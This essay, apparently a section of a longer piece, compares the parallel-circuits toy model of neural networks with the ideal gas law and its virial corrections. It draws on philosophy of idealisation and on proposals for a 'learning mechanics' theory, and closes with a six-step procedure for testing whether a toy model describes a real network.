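The network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons beat its baseline for a reason its designers hadn't intended. Other researchers established this only by changing the network and retraining it. Physicists who use the ideal gas law rarely get such surprises, because they can estimate its error before they measure anything.

### Why the ideal gas law is reliable

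Physicists derive the law from the partition function. This is a sum over all the states a gas can be in, with each state weighted by e^(−E/kT), where E is its energy. If the molecules don't interact, E is the sum of their separate energies. The exponential turns that sum into a product, so the partition function splits into one factor per molecule. Each factor is proportional to the volume, because doubling the space doubles the number of places where a molecule can be. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, give the result for N identical molecules as

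V^N f(T)^N / N!,

where f depends only on the temperature. The logarithm of this is N ln V plus terms that don't contain V. The pressure is kT times the slope of the logarithm with respect to V, so P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

In a real gas, the energy also includes a contribution from every pair of molecules close enough to attract or repel each other, and the partition function no longer splits. Physicists then use the virial expansion, which corrects the law one term at a time:

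PV/(NkT) = 1 + Bρ + Cρ² + …

Here ρ is the density, N/V. B depends on the forces between two molecules, and C depends on what happens when three are close together. Both vary with temperature. Halving the density halves the pair term and quarters the triple term, so in a thin gas the pair term is usually the only correction needed.

The left side is called the compressibility factor, and it equals 1 for an ideal gas. These are measured values for air.

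| Pressure | At 300 kelvin | At 200 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bar | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 10 bar | 0.997 | 0.977 |
| 100 bar | 0.993 | 0.814 |
| 300 bar | 1.109 | 1.019 |
| 500 bar | 1.316 | 1.394 |

The ideal gas law works very well for a car tyre and poorly for a tank of cold air at 100 bar. Testing any model at a single point can mislead. At 200 kelvin and 300 bar, the compressibility factor of air is within 2% of the ideal value, but only because the effects of attraction and repulsion happen to cancel there. At the same temperature, it is 19% below the ideal value at 100 bar and 39% above it at 500 bar.

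### How close the comparison with circuits is

Log-odds add for the same formal reason. Conditional independence makes a joint frequency a product, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

We can make the earlier comparison between the interaction term J and the forces between molecules more exact. In a thin gas, two molecules whose interaction energy at a certain distance is u are found at that distance e^(−u/kT) times as often as they would be without the interaction. The logarithm of the ratio of the joint frequency to the product of the separate frequencies is therefore −u/kT. J is the difference between two such logarithms, one for each answer, so it resembles a comparison of the same pair of molecules in two different gases. It is zero if the pair interacts equally strongly in both.

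| Point of comparison | Ideal gas | Parallel circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | More than 10²² in a litre of air, of a few kinds | Perhaps two to five, all different |
| What adds up | Logarithms of the molecules' factors | Log-odds |
| Correction for pairs | One number, B, at each temperature | A separate J for each pair, which varies with the input |
| What keeps the correction small | Low density and high temperature | Nothing that anyone has identified |

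One value of B covers every pair of molecules because it averages over a huge number of similar encounters. Five circuits have 26 possible interaction terms, from 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 groups of four and one group of five. Each term depends on the values of the features, and a researcher would have to estimate each one separately.

The researcher also can't assume that larger groups matter less. Suppose three circuits each read one fair coin, and the answer is 1 if the number of heads is odd. Any two coins carry no information about the answer, so J is zero for every pair, even though all three coins together determine the answer. Three-way interactions are rare in a thin gas because three molecules are seldom close together at once, but nothing similar limits interactions among circuits.

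The biggest difference is that circuits have no counterpart of density. Other models of neural networks do have a quantity that controls the error, such as the number of neurons in mean-field models or the width of the layer in models of superposition. These quantities limit how much circuits disturb one another's signals, but J depends on the evidence in the data. Widening the cat-and-dog network, for example, wouldn't make the shape of the nose any less predictable from the shape of the ears.

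Both models also leave out interactions that help produce the state they describe. Doyle and colleagues point out that molecules must interact at least a little to reach equilibrium, without which pressure and temperature would not be well defined, yet the ideal gas derivation assumes that they don't interact. Similarly, circuits affect one another during training because they are all adjusted to reduce one shared loss, yet the network model treats each circuit as if it had learned alone. These interactions hardly change the energy of a thin gas, but they can matter a great deal in a network. For example, training can give each of two copies of a circuit half the output weight it would need alone.

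A model can be useful even where its numbers are inaccurate. The atoms in liquid helium interact strongly, but physicists can treat it as a quantum gas without interactions. According to Doyle and colleagues, this model predicts a transition at 3.3 kelvin to a state in which a large share of the atoms occupy the same lowest-energy state. Helium does have a transition, to a superfluid (a liquid that flows without friction), but it happens at 2.17 kelvin, so the predicted temperature is about 50% too high. In his calculation of the loss, Vaintrob was likewise right that the losses should be widely separated but wrong about the figures.

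### What a false model can explain

The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not interact, which everyone who uses it knows is false, so philosophers have asked how a model with a false assumption can explain anything. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) answer by distinguishing embedded from autonomous toy models. An embedded model can explain how something actually happens if the surrounding theory justifies its idealisations. An autonomous model may show only how it could happen.

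One example of an embedded model contains only the Sun and one planet. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to add the other planets and improve the predicted orbit. The ideal gas law can be improved in a similar way, because the virial expansion that corrects it comes from the same statistical mechanics as the law itself.

Reutlinger and colleagues also discuss a gas-like model outside physics, which is a closer comparison with Vaintrob's. In the Drăgulescu-Yakovenko model of incomes, people differ only in how much money they have. At each step, two people chosen at random pool their money and divide it at random, much as colliding molecules exchange energy. The total amount of money never changes. The model reproduces important features of the distribution of incomes in many real economies, but nobody has confirmed that statistical mechanics governs economies. They conclude that the model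 explains only how such a distribution could arise.

By this standard, the parallel-circuits model shows how a network could combine several pieces of evidence well by addition alone. This is worth knowing because a part that compares the pieces might have seemed necessary. The model doesn't show that any particular network works this way.

A possible explanation can also lead to a better model. A later version of the income model let people save part of their money instead of putting all of it into the pool, and it fitted the income data more accurately. This change was based on the data, since no wider theory was available. Adding output weights to overlapping circuits is a similar change. But such changes can defeat the purpose of a toy model. Reutlinger and colleagues mention a simulation of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 people, whose characteristics came from demographic data.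 They think it is too complex for a researcher to grasp as a whole. A parallel-circuits model with all 26 interaction terms would have the same problem.

Vaintrob's model may fit better into an intermediate category. Physicists know the equations that govern quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, but the equations are extremely hard to solve at low energies. The MIT bag model instead treats quarks as moving freely inside a hard sphere. It doesn't solve the equations, but physicists justify it with an argument that connects it to them. The situation is similar for neural networks. As Simon and colleagues point out, a researcher can inspect the architecture, the training data and the rule that updates the weights, and can record every weight during training. The hard part is working out what follows from this information. A theorist could therefore hope to derive the conditions under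 which circuits become parallel. A comparable derivation is harder to imagine for the income model.

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds instead that the factors an idealised model distorts are "explanatory irrelevancies", a phrase quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. The Crooked Timber blog post *Idealisations in Economics* repeats his example of Boyle's law, the law that a gas's pressure times its volume is roughly constant at constant temperature. The standard explanation assumes that the molecules never collide with each other. Real molecules collide all the time, so the explanation's success shows that collisions don't matter for this law.

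On this account, a theorist who sets J to zero claims that interactions make no difference to the prediction at hand. Whether that is true depends on both the network and the question. In the earlier table of circuits with shared errors, ignoring J was almost harmless in some rows but harmful in others. Even a network with almost the right average loss can be badly overconfident on the few photographs where its circuits share an error.

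*Models Don't Decompose That Way* objects that many idealisations distort features that make a difference, so we can't divide a model into an accurate part and a harmlessly false part. This objection is particularly strong for circuits. A theorist can merge interacting circuits into one, so the assumption that circuits are independent helps to decide what counts as a circuit. A researcher therefore can't identify the circuits first and then treat their independence as a separate detail.

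### Descriptions, imaginary systems and limits

Researchers can also mistake an accurate description for evidence of a particular mechanism. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations with the example of a body falling through a thin medium. Early in the fall, its speed is roughly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. This formula is an approximation, an inexact description of the real body. It is exact for a second, imaginary system, a body falling in a vacuum. Norton uses "idealisation" only for a second system of this kind.

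The statement "removing both circuits lowers the log-odds by the sum of the separate effects" describes the network itself, while "the network contains two calibrated circuits with independent evidence" compares it to a second, idealized system. When the two circuits are half-weight copies of one circuit, the first statement is exactly true, but the idealized system is a poor match because both copies use the same evidence.

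Limits cause a similar problem. Norton imagines stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction until it becomes an infinitely long cylinder. As the sphere stretches, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, but the ratio for the infinite cylinder is 2. The cylinder is therefore a misleading model of a very long ellipsoid, whose ratio is close to 3π/4.

The same two copies provide an example from neural networks. Any weight decay, however weak, favours equal output weights, but with no decay an uneven split is just as good. A theorist who treated very weak decay as zero would therefore lose the prediction of equal weights, which holds for every network with some decay.

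The same question arises for infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether real networks are properly understood as approximations to infinite ones, in the way that a computer approximates a smooth curve by many short steps. They suspect something of the kind, in which case more width would mainly reduce the approximation error, but nobody has shown this in general.

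Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a related mistake. Scientists sometimes train a network to predict a natural phenomenon, explain how the network makes its predictions, and then draw conclusions about how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin argue that these conclusions don't follow even if the predictions and the explanation are both perfect, because two systems can produce the same outcomes in different ways.

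The same reasoning applies when the network is what we want to explain. Even if a toy model reproduces a network's loss curve, the network may produce that curve by a different mechanism. Oh and Jin say that identifying the mechanism takes outside evidence, such as independent theory, systems whose structure is already known, or interventions on the phenomenon itself. Interventions are far easier on a network than on an economy, because researchers can remove a part, change the data or retrain from new random weights.

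### Learning mechanics

Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that there is no alternative to idealised models. In their view, interpreting a mechanism means understanding an idealised version of it that explains the real network's behaviour well. They therefore want researchers to compile something like a recipe book of idealisations. Work on real models also relies on toy assumptions. For example, sparse autoencoders, which researchers apply to large language models, rely on an idealisation from the mathematics of recovering sparse signals. But researchers also need to know which idealisation to choose, and for parallel circuits there is little guidance on this.

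In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". They want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can easily check. It would mostly describe overall statistics, as the gas laws do, instead of following each weight.

The case for toy models rests partly on simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions between them. It can only compute a linear function of its input, but its weights still interact in complicated ways during training. With suitable inputs and starting weights, the training equations separate into independent ones, and the network learns the components of its task one after another, starting with the strongest. Ordinary networks also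 often learn simpler functions first.

Another solvable case is lazy training, where the output is non-linear in the input but almost linear in the weights. Theorists can predict how well such a network will do on new data, but because it doesn't learn features, the predictions often greatly overstate how much data a real network needs. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no general solvable model is non-linear in both the input and the weights, and that there are only special cases.

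The most practical success they describe concerns the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so the best value for a small network is too high for a large one. The theory of infinitely wide networks suggests different scaling rules, called the maximal update parameterisation. With these rules, the best learning rate for transformers trained on a collection of Wikipedia text stayed nearly constant across widths. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. The explanation is incomplete because real models are much narrower than the theory strictly requires.

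This is strong evidence that a simplified theory can help with large models. It is weaker evidence that such a theory can help explain circuits, because a good learning rate doesn't depend on which features the network uses to recognise cats. Simon and colleagues describe their theory as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They hope the theory will eventually show when the usual assumptions of mechanistic interpretability hold, such as the assumption that researchers can find a circuit in a particular subset of a network's components. The parallel-circuits model also depends on that assumption.

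They also say that a good theory should include an explicit account of where it stops working, and they expect theirs to fail for many small or hand-made networks. Networks trained on modular addition may well be among them. If so, a theory of large models could be right even though it fails on this popular test, and a complete explanation of a modular addition network could reveal little about large models.

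### Whether toy results transfer

Some researchers doubt that work on toy models is worth the effort. Simon and colleagues note a split in mechanistic interpretability between an ambitious camp that hopes for a full explanatory theory and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. A result obtained directly on a large model has an advantage for the pragmatic camp, because nobody has to ask whether it transfers from a toy model.

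Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, the most serious being that the systems theorists understand are very primitive compared with language models. They agree that building up to language models will take considerable time, but they argue that theories of small pieces can be useful on their own in the meantime, as with the learning rate. They also argue that identifying the right basic objects often makes practical questions easier to ask, as the discovery of atoms did for the rest of science. Examples support the first argument, but the second assumes that researchers are finding the right basic objects through toy models, which critics doubt.

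Another objection is that we need a theory of data instead of a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues think we need both. The objection is especially strong for parallel circuits, because J is a property of the features and the answers. We could know everything about how a network trains and still not know whether two clues to an animal's species are conditionally independent.

Simon and colleagues reply to critics who say that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters by arguing that researchers will probably have to study networks at every level, from the physics up to something like psychology. Other critics point out that decades of work have not produced a complete theory. Simon and colleagues respond that the systems worth explaining are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This response shows that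 the lack of a theory is not a reason to give up, but it gives no reason to expect success.

A final objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. The replies are that theory is already useful, that human experts will probably remain involved, and that human oversight requires a theory humans can follow. The second reply is a forecast, while the third would hold even if an AI system discovered the theory.

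It makes more sense to ask whether a particular claim transfers than whether toy models do in general, because the experiments in earlier sections gave mixed results. The remedy for logit inflation that worked so well on modular arithmetic didn't help on ImageNet, but interference weights did appear in a small language model.

Toy networks can also be useful for testing methods, even if their mechanisms don't appear anywhere else. A researcher who applies a new method to a large language model usually has no known solution to check the results against. If the method finds 30 circuits, nobody can tell whether 30 is right. Testing the method on a toy network with a known solution can show that it is unreliable before anyone depends on it. Toy models also make mistakes easier to find. Albantakis describes this benefit in consciousness research, where small worked examples made one prominent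 theory specific enough to criticize.

The two-table model, the lazy-training account and the condensation theory can all produce the late fall in test loss seen in grokking, so the fall gives no reason to prefer one over the others. They can be distinguished only by their other predictions, such as ungrokking. Each model has some support from its own predictions, and they may describe different networks or different aspects of the same network.

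### A procedure for checking a toy model

A researcher who suspects that the cat-and-dog network uses parallel ear and nose circuits could check the model in the following order.

1. State what the model leaves out. Here, that includes the inside of each circuit, any overlap in the evidence, any neurons the circuits share and the effect of each circuit on the other's training. For each omission, write down why it shouldn't change the prediction in question. Someone who wants to predict the effect of ablation in a finished network can ignore how the circuits affected each other's training, but someone who wants to predict what further training will do can't.

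2. Derive a prediction that a rival model denies. Suppose each circuit alone is right on 99% of photographs. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about one photograph in 10,000. If they share half their errors, both should be wrong on about 50. A low average loss would be a worse test, because many different mechanisms can produce one. Ungrokking gave the two-circuit theory of grokking a test of the right kind.

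3. Test the prediction on unseen cases. Choose the circuits, and fit any constants, on one set of photographs. Then use new photographs, and afterwards new networks trained from different random weights. New photographs show whether the researcher has overfitted the description of one network. New networks show whether the model describes a regular result of training or an accident of one run.

4. Measure the interaction, and compare it with the effect. Run the joint ablation test described earlier, and estimate J separately from the frequencies of the features. Look at individual photographs as well as the average. If the separate effects are 1.4 and 1.0 but the joint effect is 3.0 on half the photographs and 1.8 on the rest, the average is exactly the predicted 2.4, and the model is wrong by 25% on every photograph. This is the same trap as the air at 200 kelvin and 300 bar.

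5. Vary the scale. Train networks of several widths, with different amounts of data and more kinds of animal. An error that comes from averaging over too few neurons should roughly halve when the width quadruples. An error that comes from overlapping evidence should stay about the same, provided that the wider network still uses the same features. Measurements of this kind might also reveal what plays the part of density for circuits, if anything does.

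6. Record where the model fails. Engineers can rely on the ideal gas law partly because other people have measured compressibility factors for many gases at many temperatures and pressures, including those where the law is useless. A similar table for parallel circuits would give the task, the network, the pair of circuits and the size of the interaction. It would have to include the failures, because a researcher with a new network needs to know whether it resembles the networks where addition worked or the ones where it didn't.
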